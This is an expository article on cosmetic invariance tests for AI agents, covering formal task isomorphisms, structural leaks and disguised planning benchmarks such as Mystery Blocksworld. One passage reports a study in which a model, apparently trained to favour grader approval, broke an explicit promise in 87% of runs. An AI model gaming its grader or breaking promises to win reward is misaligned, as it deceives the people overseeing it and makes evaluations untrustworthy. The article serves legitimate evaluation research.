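# Defining structure-preserving transformations for cosmetic invariance tests of agents

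## What a cosmetic invariance test is

A cosmetic invariance test is an experiment on an artificial agent, a system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and is scored on the results. The experimenter changes a task's appearance, wording or labels, but not the task itself, and checks whether the agent still behaves the same way. A robot that sorts blocks should sort them the same way under a different lamp. A booking program should buy the same ticket whether the customer writes "book a flight to Oslo" or "I need a flight to Oslo".

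The idea comes from metamorphic testing, a method in software engineering. Engineers often cannot specify a program's correct output, but they can specify how two of its outputs should relate. For example, on a map without one-way streets, a route planner should find the same distance from A to B as from B to A. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes the source input from the follow-up input that a tester builds from it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) applied the method to language software under the name "invariance test". In one such test, a program that rates sentences as positive or negative should keep the same rating when the place name in a sentence is swapped. The paper paired this with a directional expectation test, in which the change should affect the answer in a known way.

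Agents complicate these tests because they act many times in a row. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a change at one step alters what the agent observes, which then affects every later choice. One early misreading can therefore cause the whole run to fail.

### Agents, environments and policies

The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a simulated room, a website, or a company's order system. Many of the agents now being tested are large language models, which are programs that produce text, connected to a set of tools. A tool is ordinary software that the model runs by writing the tool's name and inputs. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* describes a tool as a contract between software that does the same thing every time and an agent whose behavior may vary.

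*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) divides a tool-using agent's situation into a hidden state and an observation, which is the part the agent sees. The hidden state contains what the user really wants, the code inside each tool and the condition of the services behind it. The observation contains the request, the list of tools with their names, descriptions and inputs, and the output of any tool the agent has already run. A cosmetic change to the task may alter the observation and the spelling of the actions, but it must not change the hidden state or add or remove information that the agent needs.

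The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action from what it has observed. A programmer can write a policy by hand, but a language model's policy comes from training, and experimenters have to infer it from behaviour because they can't read it directly from the model. The original is the unchanged task, and a variant is a version that a transformation produces from it.

### An agent that fills orders

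Take an agent that fills orders for a shop. It receives one order number and has three tools.

| Tool | Description the agent reads | What the tool needs |
|---|---|---|
| lookup | Returns the item code for an order | an order number |
| reserve | Sets one unit aside and returns a reservation number | an item code |
| confirm | Completes the order | a reservation number |

The agent must confirm the order within six steps. Each call counts as one step, even if the environment rejects it. Each tool needs something the previous one returns, so the shortest solution is lookup, reserve, confirm, which leaves three steps for mistakes or double-checking.

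After the run, a success checker reads the order database and passes the run if the order is confirmed. It does not check what the agent wrote along the way. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) defines tasks similarly, as a description, a starting state, a set of tools and a verifier that compares the starting state with the final one. Its flight-booking verifier, for instance, checks that the reservation is confirmed and has the right passenger's name. Two runs that reach the same successful end state by different routes both pass, which suits a test where the wording is supposed to vary.

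### A plain case, a structural case and a doubtful one

Suppose the experimenter renames the tool `lookup` to `find`. The tool's description and the item code it returns stay the same, and the environment accepts `find` wherever it used to accept `lookup`. This change is clearly cosmetic. The only difference in the correct behaviour is that the agent should now write `find` where it used to write `lookup`. The experimenter hopes to see behaviour that changes exactly to match the renaming, which is called equivariant behaviour.

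An agent that calls `lookup` out of habit gets an error and loses a step. If it then checks the tool list and calls `find`, it finishes in four steps and passes the checker. If it calls `lookup` six times, it fails. A tester who records only success will miss the error when the agent recovers, so the number of steps and rejected calls is worth recording too.

Now suppose that every name and description stays the same, but a reservation lapses unless the agent uses it on the next step. The task has changed, even though the screen looks identical. The three-call solution still works, so the change is easy to overlook. But an agent that calls lookup, reserve, lookup again to double-check, and then confirm would have succeeded in four steps on the original task, while here the environment rejects the confirm call. The agent can still reserve and confirm again, finishing on step six with no steps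 left. A resilient agent might therefore keep a perfect success rate even though the new rule has removed most of its room for error, so an unchanged score doesn't prove that the task is unchanged.

Whether one catches this depends on how strictly one defines "the same task". *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò et al., 2026) requires that any correct solution to the original also be correct for the variant, and vice versa. The expiring reservation fails that requirement because the four-call run no longer works. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) uses a looser standard, under which a change preserves meaning if the tool that solves the task is still available and still works. Read literally, this standard would allow the expiring reservation. It also allows variants that add a cheaper equivalent tool, and the paper tests such variants. Those tests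 are useful, but a new tool gives the agent a new action, so the variants are not cosmetic in the sense used here. The stricter standard is safer, and a one-to-one translation between the two versions makes it exact.

It is unclear whether renaming confirm to force_confirm is cosmetic when the description and code stay the same. It could be considered cosmetic because the tool's effects are the same and the description still states them correctly. But the new name may itself be information, since "force" in software usually signals that a command overrides a safety check. A careful agent might hesitate, look for a gentler tool or ask the customer for permission, and it would be odd to score that as a failure to understand the task.

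The evidence suggests that tool names and descriptions affect how agents behave. Anthropic reports that whether tool names were grouped by prefix or suffix noticeably affected its evaluation results. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that some edits to a tool's description alone led models to use the tool up to ten times as often. Tajdini and colleagues tested a shopping agent that has two actions, "search" and "click". After training meant to make it robust, the agent earned a reward of 76.0 when the actions were renamed "find" and "press". When the original names were swapped, so that each referred to the other action, the reward fell to zero.

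Neutral and misleading new names are different interventions, and `force_confirm` is closer to misleading. A tester who wants a cosmetic variant should choose a name like `complete`. The `force_confirm` version may still be worth running as a separate test of how the agent weighs an alarming name against a reassuring description.

### Why experimenters run such tests

Two agents could be trained on the original order task until both fill every order in three steps. The first works out from the request and the tool descriptions which calls would get the order confirmed, and makes them. The second has learned a routine in which the word lookup in the tool list triggers a call to lookup, an item code triggers reserve, and a reservation number triggers confirm. Their scores are equal, and their transcripts may well be identical. Training that rewards only confirmed orders therefore gives the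 first agent no advantage. Tajdini and colleagues observe the same of policies that read descriptions compared with policies that rely on a familiar name or a position in the list.

The two agents may behave differently once the tools are renamed. The first reads the new list and continues, while the second no longer sees the name that triggered its action. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) built the experiments in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* on this ambiguity and found that some agents kept writing "click" after the action had been renamed "press", even when they were given the valid actions.

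There is a theoretical reason to expect both kinds of agent. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AI systems pursue, treats an agent's behaviour as the product of many internal patterns, each of which gains influence when the actions it promotes earn reward. One pattern might be a general pursuit of reward, and another might be a narrow reflex, such as grabbing trash whenever it comes into view. A patchwork of reflexes can score as well as a general pursuit if it covers every situation in training. The essay argues that varied training works against the patchwork, because general patterns that already work in an unfamiliar situation are rewarded there, but it allows that real training may be repetitive enough for a patchwork to suffice. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it suggests that agents with narrow training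 should be more fragile under cosmetic change.

A good score can be misleading. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a video game agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but headed for the end of the level. Moving the coin changes the task, so this was not a cosmetic test, but it exposed the same problem, because the training results could not show whether the agent had learned to get the coin or to go right.

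A cosmetic change may not distinguish the order-filling agents, because a cue-driven agent can behave the same way if the change happens to miss its cue. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model navigate small grid mazes, then reflected, rotated and transposed the mazes and swapped start and goal. They found no statistically significant difference in any measure. Yet a key that opened nothing influenced the same model's behavior. When two equally short paths led to the goal and the key lay on one of them, the model picked it up in 67.3% of runs. Invariance is always relative to a particular transformation, so passing a rotation test doesn't show that an agent will ignore a useless key.

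Conversely, an agent with no memorised routine can do worse after renaming because the new names are harder to work with. *ALIAS* (2026) studied models writing specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how software should behave. It found that renaming lowered one model's correctness by 4.9 percentage points on tasks the model had never seen.

No cosmetic change can reveal some differences between agents. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies models that may be pursuing the approval of their grader, the automatic process that scores them, instead of what their developers intend. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two aims produce the same actions. Renaming lookup would not help, because a confirmed order satisfies both aims. The researchers instead trained copies of a model on invented documents that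 gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model broke an explicit promise in 87% of runs when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and in 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. A cosmetic test checks only whether competent behaviour depends on familiar surroundings.

### The order of work

A sound test proceeds in roughly this order, and errors made early are hard to repair later.

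1. State the structure. For the order task, this means writing down the three tools and their effects, the six-step limit, what the agent learns and when, and what the checker accepts.
2. Choose a transformation. It should target something the agent could plausibly be leaning on, such as a tool name that appeared throughout its training.
3. Apply it everywhere. If lookup becomes find in the tool list but an error message still recommends lookup, the agent receives false information, and the variant contains a structural leak: an unintended change to the task itself.
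4. Check the result before any agent sees it. A script can replay known runs on both versions with the names translated. It should include failures and roundabout successes, since the shortest solution alone would not have revealed the expiring reservation.
5. Grade the changes by severity. The name lookup might become find, then get_record, then tool_7. Gupta grades rewordings of the request in this way, starting with synonyms and adding reordered constraints, irrelevant details and full paraphrases at higher levels.
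6. Run the agent repeatedly on the original and on each variant. Language models often answer differently when given the same input twice, so de Zarzà and colleagues include an "identity" transformation that changes nothing, to measure how much results vary by themselves. A control agent with no special exposure to the original should run too, to show whether the variant is harder in itself.
7. Interpret the difference. A drop counts as a break only if it exceeds that ordinary variation and the control agent does not share it, and even then it is a further step to any conclusion about what the agent was pursuing.

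## Writing down the task structure that must stay fixed

The order-filling example has so far relied on informal judgement that renaming `lookup` leaves the task alone and that making a reservation lapse changes it. For a small task, a tester can replace that judgement with a calculation by describing the original and the variant mathematically, stating which part of one corresponds to which part of the other, and checking a few equations. Most real tasks are too large for this, but testers can still use the same equations to decide what belongs on a checklist.

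### States, actions and rewards

The usual description is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions*, define it by five parts:

- S, the set of states the task can be in
- A, the set of actions
- T, the transition probabilities, where T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′
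- R, the rewards, where R(s, a) is the number the agent earns by taking action a in state s
- γ (gamma), the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

The agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards. The first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. In the order task, the state includes whether the agent holds a reservation. It also includes the number of steps used, unless the tester handles the limit separately as a horizon, a fixed length for every run. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a horizon and also specifies how likely each starting state is and which actions each state allows.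 A tester needs to specify starting states and allowed actions because a new layout can keep every rule and still start the agent on a different screen or grey out a button.

An MDP assumes that the agent sees the whole state, which is rarely true of agents that use tools. The item code is in the shop's database from the start, but the agent doesn't know it until it calls `lookup`. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) covers this case by adding a set of possible observations, the probability O(a, s′, o) of seeing observation o after action a leads to state s′, and a starting belief b(s), the probability that the task begins in state s. One observation may not identify the state, so the agent may need its whole history of actions and observations to choose well. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Nguyen, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot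 facing two drawers that look the same from above. One is locked, and the robot can find out which only by pulling.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that work in customer-management software, describes its tasks as POMDPs. A simulated customer answers the agent, so the agent's later observations depend on its earlier messages. This means a cosmetic test can change the task by accident. The simulated customer is part of the environment, so if new wording makes it answer differently, the transition probabilities have changed even though the tester edited only text.

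### An exact translation between two tasks

To show that a variant is the same task, the tester needs three maps. The map f sends each original state to a state of the variant, g does the same for actions, and h for observations. Each map must be one-to-one and leave nothing over on either side. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, set out the conditions under which such maps form an isomorphism. They were studying separately trained agents that have to cooperate without having agreed on labels, so their definition covers several agents at once. For a single agent, and with a small v marking the variant's own probabilities and rewards, the conditions are:

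- Transitions: Tᵛ(f(s), g(a), f(s′)) = T(s, a, s′)
- Rewards: Rᵛ(f(s), g(a)) = R(s, a)
- Observations: Oᵛ(g(a), f(s′), h(o)) = O(a, s′, o)
- Start: bᵛ(f(s)) = b(s)

The two tasks must also have the same horizon, and the same discount if they use one. The equations must hold for every state, action and observation, including those a good agent would never encounter.

The transition condition is simpler when no chance is involved. For such tasks, *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (van der Pol, Kipf and colleagues, 2020) requires that if action a takes s to s′, then g(a) takes f(s) to f(s′). Translating before acting must therefore lead to the same state as translating afterwards.

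Writing these maps while building a variant is much easier than finding them afterwards. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran, in *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the symmetries of an MDP is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from their labels. Standard solvers work well in the average case, but a tester who has just renamed a tool already knows the mapping and only has to check it.

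### The order task in numbers

The agent receives a reward of 1 for confirming the order and 0 for everything else, and the discount is 0.9. Four states are enough if the six-step limit serves as the horizon: nothing known, code known, unit reserved and order confirmed. The shortest solution earns its reward on the third call, after two rounds of discounting, so its return is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81.

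Renaming `lookup` to `find` changes g, which now maps `lookup` to `find`, and h, which now maps the old tool list to the new one. The probabilities and rewards don't change, so the return is still 0.81.

Suppose a new layout splits the tools over two pages. The first page has only `lookup`. Turning the page takes one step and makes all three tools usable. The shortest solution now takes four calls, and the return falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The table compares the original with the paged layout and with the lapsing reservation from the earlier example.

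| State and call | Original | `lookup` renamed | Tools on two pages | Reservation lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known, lookup | Code known | Code known | Code known, first page showing | Code known |
| Code known, reserve | Unit reserved | Unit reserved | Call rejected, no unit reserved | Unit reserved |
| Unit reserved, confirm | Confirmed, reward 1 | Confirmed, reward 1 | Confirmed, reward 1 | Confirmed, reward 1 |
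| Unit reserved, lookup | Unit reserved | Unit reserved | Unit reserved | Code known |
| Best return | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.81 |

The transition equation fails in the paged layout. In the original, T(code known, reserve, unit reserved) = 1, but in the variant the same call from the matching state cannot reserve anything, so the left side of the equation is 0 and the right side is 1.

No choice of maps can make the two tasks isomorphic. Treutlein and colleagues showed that a policy and its translation earn the same expected return in isomorphic tasks, so the best returns would have to be equal, but here they are 0.81 and 0.729. Suppose the tester matches "code known" to the state in which the agent has the code and has already turned the page. Then `reserve` works as it should, but `lookup` no longer leads to the matching state, because it leaves the agent on the first page. If the tester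 instead matches every original state to a second-page state, the transitions agree but the start condition fails, because runs begin on the first page.

Comparing best returns is a quick way to catch a structural change, but equal returns don't prove that the structure is the same. The lapsing reservation also gives 0.81, and the difference appears only in the fourth row of calls, where the agent looks the order up again. If the discount γ were 1, the paged layout and the original would both return 1, so the score would not reflect the delay even though the transition equation would still fail.

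### Why the agent should usually change its behaviour

Suppose the maps pass every check. The agent should then behave in the variant as the translation of its old behaviour. If π(s, a) is the probability that it chose action a in state s, its new policy should satisfy

πᵛ(f(s), g(a)) = π(s, a).

If an agent calls `lookup` 95% of the time at the start of the original task, exact equivariance requires it to call `find` 95% of the time at the start of the variant. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues, 2020) illustrates equivariance with a cart that balances a pole. The push that saves a pole falling to the right is the mirror image of the push that saves a pole falling to the left. Invariance is the special case in which g leaves all actions unchanged, as with a new background colour, so the agent should act the same way in both versions.

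For a partially observed task, the rule applies to histories. The tester translates every action and observation in the history, then checks whether the agent chooses the translated next action with the same probability as it chose the original. In the grid mazes that Arghal and colleagues rotated, the best policy for the new maze is the old best policy, rotated, so a script that compared moves without translating them would mark a perfect agent wrong nearly everywhere.

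The four equations describe the task, but they don't guarantee that a real agent will be equivariant, because the agent may still respond to a name. *Eureka* (2026) describes a system for coordinating agents in scientific research and proves that the system's control decisions are preserved under renaming, but only if its policies depend on nothing except structure. The paper adds that agents working in natural language do not have this property automatically, so it has to be tested.

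An agent can also fail to be equivariant without losing reward. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a task with symmetries has at least one best policy that respects them, though other best policies may not. Treutlein and colleagues use a game with ten levers, nine of which give the full reward when both players choose the same one. In a one-player version, an agent might always pull the leftmost of the nine equal levers. If the tester shuffles those nine, an equivariant agent would follow its old lever to the new position, but an agent that keeps pulling the leftmost one gets the same reward. A tester should report this harmless dependence on position separately from a loss of reward.

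### When several states may count as one

Some harmless changes have no one-to-one translation between the original states and the new ones. Suppose the order page now appears with one of ten background patterns, chosen at random for each run. Each original state then corresponds to ten new ones, one for each pattern.

A homomorphism allows this. It is a map that may send several states, or several actions, to one, provided that it keeps the rewards and transitions intact. Here it runs from the variant back to the original and simply drops the pattern. Write x for a state of the variant and c for a call. The reward equation looks as before, R(f(x), g(c)) = Rᵛ(x, c). The transition equation becomes a sum:

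T(f(x), g(c), f(x′)) = Σ Tᵛ(x, c, x″), over all x″ with f(x″) = f(x′).

The chance of reaching "unit reserved" in the original must equal the total chance of reaching any of its ten patterned copies. The map g may differ from state to state.

Bisimulation is a closely related idea with a stricter rule about actions. Dean and Givan, in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, group states so that, for each action, all states in a group have the same chance of moving to any given group. Panangaden and colleagues' definition also requires equal rewards. Both definitions compare the same action across states, and Rezaei-Shoshtari, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient*, describe this exact matching as a strong limitation that homomorphisms remove. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, gives the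 example of walking, where "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left is planted and the left leg when the right is planted. Grouping states by the effect of each named action would miss that these are the same move. Bisimulation is therefore enough for a new background, but a mirrored room needs a map that translates actions.

A policy for the original task can be used in the patterned version by ignoring the pattern. Panangaden and colleagues show that the policy keeps its value, whether or not it is the best one. An agent whose calls vary with the pattern isn't following any such policy, and the test is meant to detect that variation.

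Many-to-one maps are safe for additions that do nothing, such as a backdrop or a decorative border, but they are less suitable for actions. If the tester adds a tool called `hold` that does exactly what `reserve` does, a homomorphism exists and the best return is still 0.81. The variant is not cosmetic, though, because it has a new action.

Researchers who use these maps to shrink large problems often find the exact conditions too demanding. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, call them too restrictive for many practical applications. Testers can meet the conditions more easily because they can often build the variant as a thin layer that translates names in both directions and uses the original program for everything else.

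Where an exact match isn't possible, the mismatch should be quantified. Suppose the variant runs on a less reliable server that drops 2% of calls, and the agent retries them. The expected return falls from 0.81 to about 0.805, which is probably tolerable in a three-call task. Long tasks are riskier. Rosas's limit on the error from an inexact simplification multiplies the single-step mismatch by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at a discount of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99.

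### The same information, no more and no less

Each observation in the variant must reveal exactly as much about the state as the original observation did. In other words, after any history in the original and its translation in the variant, an ideal observer must hold the same belief, meaning the probability it gives to each state. An exact isomorphism guarantees this, because the observer would start from the same probabilities and update them by the same amounts.

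A many-to-one map doesn't guarantee that the task stays the same. In the example of the robot and the two drawers, a tester might vary the paint with a program that happens to always paint the unlocked drawer green. Pulling each drawer has the same effect as before, opening the right one earns the same reward, and the observation probabilities still match when summed over all the colours. But a robot that notices the pattern can tell which drawer is locked without pulling either, which removes the hardest part of the task. The sums must match, and, whatever the agent has already seen, each decoration must also be equally likely in every state that remains possible. In practice, the program that picks the decoration should never read the hidden state.

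A transformation can also remove information the agent needs. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (2024) points out that an agent can't tell apart two states that produce the same observation, so it must act the same way after matching histories. Suppose a narrow column on the new order page cuts off the last digit of the item code, making two products look alike. If each is equally likely and the environment rejects a wrong code, the agent can only guess. Half the time it finishes in three calls and earns 0.81; otherwise it needs a fourth call and earns 0.729. Its average reward is about 0.77, compared with 0.81 when the full code is visible, even though the tools are the same.

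### A list for tasks too open to model

Before making any variant, the tester can write down what has to stay fixed, even when the task involves a web browser or a company's email, whose states nobody can list in full. The nine entries below come mostly from the parts of a POMDP, plus a few things that formal models tend to leave out.

| What must stay fixed | In the order task | A change that would break it |
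|---|---|---|
| Goal | The customer wants this order confirmed | The request becomes "deal with this order", which could mean cancelling it |
| Success checker | Passes if the database shows a confirmed order | The checker also searches the log for the word "lookup" |
| Action effects | `reserve` sets one unit aside | A new wrapper repeats slow calls and sets two aside |
| Available actions | Three tools, all usable from the start | One new tool looks up and reserves in a single call |
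| Information | The item code appears only after `lookup` | The new page prints the code beside the order number |
| Step and token limits | Six calls, and enough room for all the text | Longer tool descriptions push earlier results out of the model's reach |
| Costs | Every call uses one step, even a rejected one | Rejected calls become free |
| Permissions | The agent may confirm without asking | A new instruction requires a manager's approval |
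| Stakes | An ordinary shop order | The story turns the item into a hospital's last dose of a drug |

Language models can handle only a limited number of tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) at a time. Length is therefore part of the task structure, even when added words mean nothing.

The list is easier to apply if the tester first identifies which part of the task a change affects. Zhou and colleagues sort their changes by whether they affect observations, actions, transitions or rewards. Their extra tools change which actions are available, and their temporary service failures change what actions do, so both are structural by the standard used here. Typos and paraphrases change only what the agent reads, so they could be cosmetic. They still need checking, because a typo in the order number removes information the agent needs.

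The success checker is easy to forget because the agent never sees it. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes a program that uses a language model to generate variants of desktop tasks with different starting conditions or details. A second program checks the variants, and a person reviews any that were meant to change only the starting state but also changed the scoring script. The study found that only 93 of 332 usable tasks from the OSWorld benchmark allowed a change of details, mainly because many scoring scripts compare the agent's work with reference files that the researchers could not recreate. Renaming a file in such a task may well make a correct run fail.

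For an invariance test, the list has to include the available tools. *CRM-Agent-Bench* treats tool access as a separate policy that can change without changing the task, which works for a benchmark that compares different ways of giving agents tools. Under that definition, though, someone running an invariance test could remove `reserve` and call the variant the same task.

A technical decision can change permissions as a side effect. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, explains in its guide *Auxiliary Virtual Machines* that a task using a second machine needs full internet permission, because the connection to that machine runs over the internet. A tester who moves the shop's database to such a machine, perhaps only to change how it looks, may also give the agent internet access. Stakes are harder to specify, because a reward of 1 for confirming is the same whether the item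 is a mug or a medicine, even though a careful agent has good reason to double-check the medicine.

Games can share every invariant on a written list and still not be isomorphic. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three investigation games around a written set of invariants: four stages in a fixed order, the same four types of action, turn limits, and one use of each information source per stage. Only the story was meant to differ, with one game about a disease outbreak, one about a computer fault and one about a stolen diamond. They call the games structurally isomorphic. But the diamond game has 15 documents and the other two have 12, while the computer game has five characters to talk to and the others have seven. The games are therefore not isomorphic in the strict sense, because their documents and characters can't all be matched one-to-one.

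The researchers argue that the differences are minor because the extra documents and characters work in the same way as the rest. The numbers partly support this. Talking made up 28.6% of actions in the disease game and 18.3% in the diamond game, although both have seven characters, so the number of characters can't explain that gap. In the computer game the share was 6.2%, a much bigger drop than having two fewer characters would suggest. Differences in content are harder to rule out. A conversation in one game may bring the agent closer to the answer than a conversation in another, and none of the listed invariants measures this.

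Any list of this kind has the same weakness. Its entries are judgements about categories, such as "the information is the same", whereas the equations compare individual states and calls. Two tasks can agree on all nine entries and still differ in a rule that nobody wrote down. The lapsing reservation would be such a rule if the tester had described `reserve` only as "sets one unit aside". Without the maps, there is also no proof that a translated policy earns the same return. Replaying known runs on both versions can expose some of these gaps, and for code a test suite is often used for this, but both cover only the cases that someone chose to try. Even a complete set of maps would not measure the effect of the background knowledge that words carry, which can make an identical task easier or harder for a particular agent.

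## Why an exact relabelling can still make a task harder

A complete set of maps shows that a variant has the same structure as the original. An ideal solver, which works only from the stated rules and has unlimited memory and computing power, will then do equally well on both, but a real agent may not. Testers therefore need to distinguish three standards: the same structure, the same difficulty for an ideal solver, and the same difficulty for the agent they are testing.

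Two tasks can be equally hard for an ideal solver and still differ in structure, as in the example of the lapsing reservation. Even when both difficulty for an ideal solver and structure match, a particular agent may do better on one task than the other, because its memory is limited and its training has made some words more familiar than others. A difficulty shift is a change in how hard a task is for a given solver while the structure stays the same.

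Suppose a tester replaces the meaningful words in the order task with invented ones. The tool `k3` takes a wug number and returns a blick code. The tool `p8` takes a blick code, sets one blick aside and returns a dax number. The tool `m5` takes a dax number and completes the wug. The request reads "complete wug 4417". Three calls still solve the task, the best return is still 0.81, and a search program would find the solution instantly. But the agent has to work out a chain of steps that the words "order", "item" and "reservation" used to make obvious.

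### Puzzles with the same structure

Psychologists call two puzzles problem isomorphs if they have the same structure. The best-known family comes from the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves three disks of different sizes between three pegs. The solver may move only one disk at a time, only from the top of a peg, and never onto a smaller disk.

In one disguised version, three monsters of different sizes each hold a globe, and the solver changes the sizes of the globes. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, give its rules:

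- Only one globe may change at a time.
- If two globes are the same size, only the one held by the larger monster may change.
- A globe may not change to the size of a globe that a larger monster is holding.

Each monster corresponds to a disk and each globe size to a peg, and the largest monster is the smallest disk. Two monsters with globes of the same size are two disks on the same peg, so the second rule is the rule that only the top disk on a peg can be moved. Both puzzles have 27 legal arrangements.

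Disguising a puzzle can make it far harder for people. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985), in *Why Are Some Problems Hard?*, compared several isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi. The hardest took 29.39 minutes to solve, about 16 times as long as the easiest, the ordinary disks and pegs, which took 1.83 minutes. Not every disguise has this effect. Greeno (1974) and Jeffries, Polson and colleagues (1977) replaced the missionaries and cannibals of a river-crossing puzzle with creatures such as elves and men, and found no measurable change in solution times or moves.

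Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the difference in difficulty to working memory. In a version where monsters pass globes to each other, the solver checks a move by comparing existing globes. If the globes change size instead, the solver must imagine the new size before comparing it, and so has one more thing to hold in mind. This small extra load can make it impossible to plan two moves ahead. People spent most of their time on slow moves that brought them no closer to the goal. Once they knew the rules well enough to plan pairs of moves, they finished quickly, and at about the same speed in every version. Kotovsky and Kushmerick also wrote a program that could hold about five items in memory. The moves it made correlated with people's at 0.70 on average, compared with 0.44 for a program that moved at random.

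Lewis and Spoor (1993), in *Thinking With a Mouse*, argue that people struggle to imagine the moves in a size-changing puzzle because real objects don't suddenly change size. They doubt that memory is the main obstacle. In their experiment, students who could click on a display solved the puzzle in about half the time taken by students using paper, though only six people were in the paper group. The display gave no advantage on the Tower of Hanoi.

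Their display also allowed illegal moves. Disks can sit on a peg in the wrong order, so the Tower of Hanoi has 60 possible arrangements when illegal ones count, while the monster puzzle still has 27. The two puzzles were therefore not isomorphic under the strict definition, which covers every action the environment accepts. This mismatch is unlikely to explain the result, since the puzzle with fewer arrangements was harder. But a tester who checks only legal moves would miss the mismatch.

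Practice reduces the difficulty. Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000), in *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, gave people 12 problems in each of three isomorphs and found that they generally got faster from one isomorph to the next. Only 2 of the 37 participants could accurately describe what the puzzles had in common. If an agent keeps a memory between tasks, the tester should therefore vary the order of the original and the variants.

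### Blocksworld in disguise

Blocksworld plays a similar role in research on automated planning. The solver has one hand and a set of blocks, and must build a given arrangement by picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking them. Researchers usually write such tasks in PDDL, a formal language for specifying what must be true before each action and what the action changes. A classical planner is a program that uses these definitions to search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. It doesn't use the meanings of the names, so it treats an action the same way whether it is called `pickup` or `attack`.

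Drew McDermott introduced disguised domains at the 1998 International Planning Competition to check that the planners didn't depend on knowledge of particular domains. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to language models. Its roughly 26,250 prompts test planning and related skills, such as checking whether a plan would work. The benchmark includes versions of Blocksworld and of Logistics, a package-delivery domain, in which misleading words or random strings replace the usual names. The disguised Blocksworld is called Mystery Blocksworld. In its misleading version, `pickup` becomes `attack`, `unstack` becomes `feast`, and the fact that the hand is empty becomes `harmony`.

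Early language models failed almost completely at planning tasks when the names were changed. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4, given no examples, solved 210 of 600 ordinary Blocksworld tasks, but only 1 with misleading names and none with random names. They concluded that its successes probably came from pattern matching, since reasoning should still work when the names change.

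The monster puzzles are a reason to doubt that last step. People who need two minutes for the Tower of Hanoi and half an hour for a disguised version of it are reasoning both times. Valmeekam and colleagues tested 50 people on ordinary Blocksworld, and 39 produced a valid plan, but without a test on the disguised version, the result doesn't show how much the disguise would have hurt human solvers. Even so, it is hard to attribute a fall from 210 to zero entirely to extra effort.

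*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports better results for a newer model, OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocksworld tasks and 37.3% with random names, and its average time rose from 40 seconds to 111. The classical planner Fast Downward solved every task in both versions in about a quarter of a second. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports a fall from 94% to 52% on Logistics.

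By 2026 the gap had nearly closed for the strongest model tested in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025). The researchers generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks, then replaced every action, object and predicate name with a random string. (A predicate is a property or relation that can be true or false, such as one block being on another.) The GPT-4 and o1-preview rows below come from much smaller tasks, so the useful comparison is within each row.

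| Solver | Ordinary names | Random names | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 of 600 | 0 of 600 | Valmeekam and colleagues |
| o1-preview | 587 of 600 | 224 of 600 | *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 of 360 | 93 of 360 | Corrêa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 205 of 360 | 152 of 360 | Corrêa and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 of 360 | 203 of 360 | Corrêa and colleagues |
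| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 of 360 | 231 of 360 | Corrêa and colleagues |
| Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner | 234 of 360 | 234 of 360 | Corrêa and colleagues |

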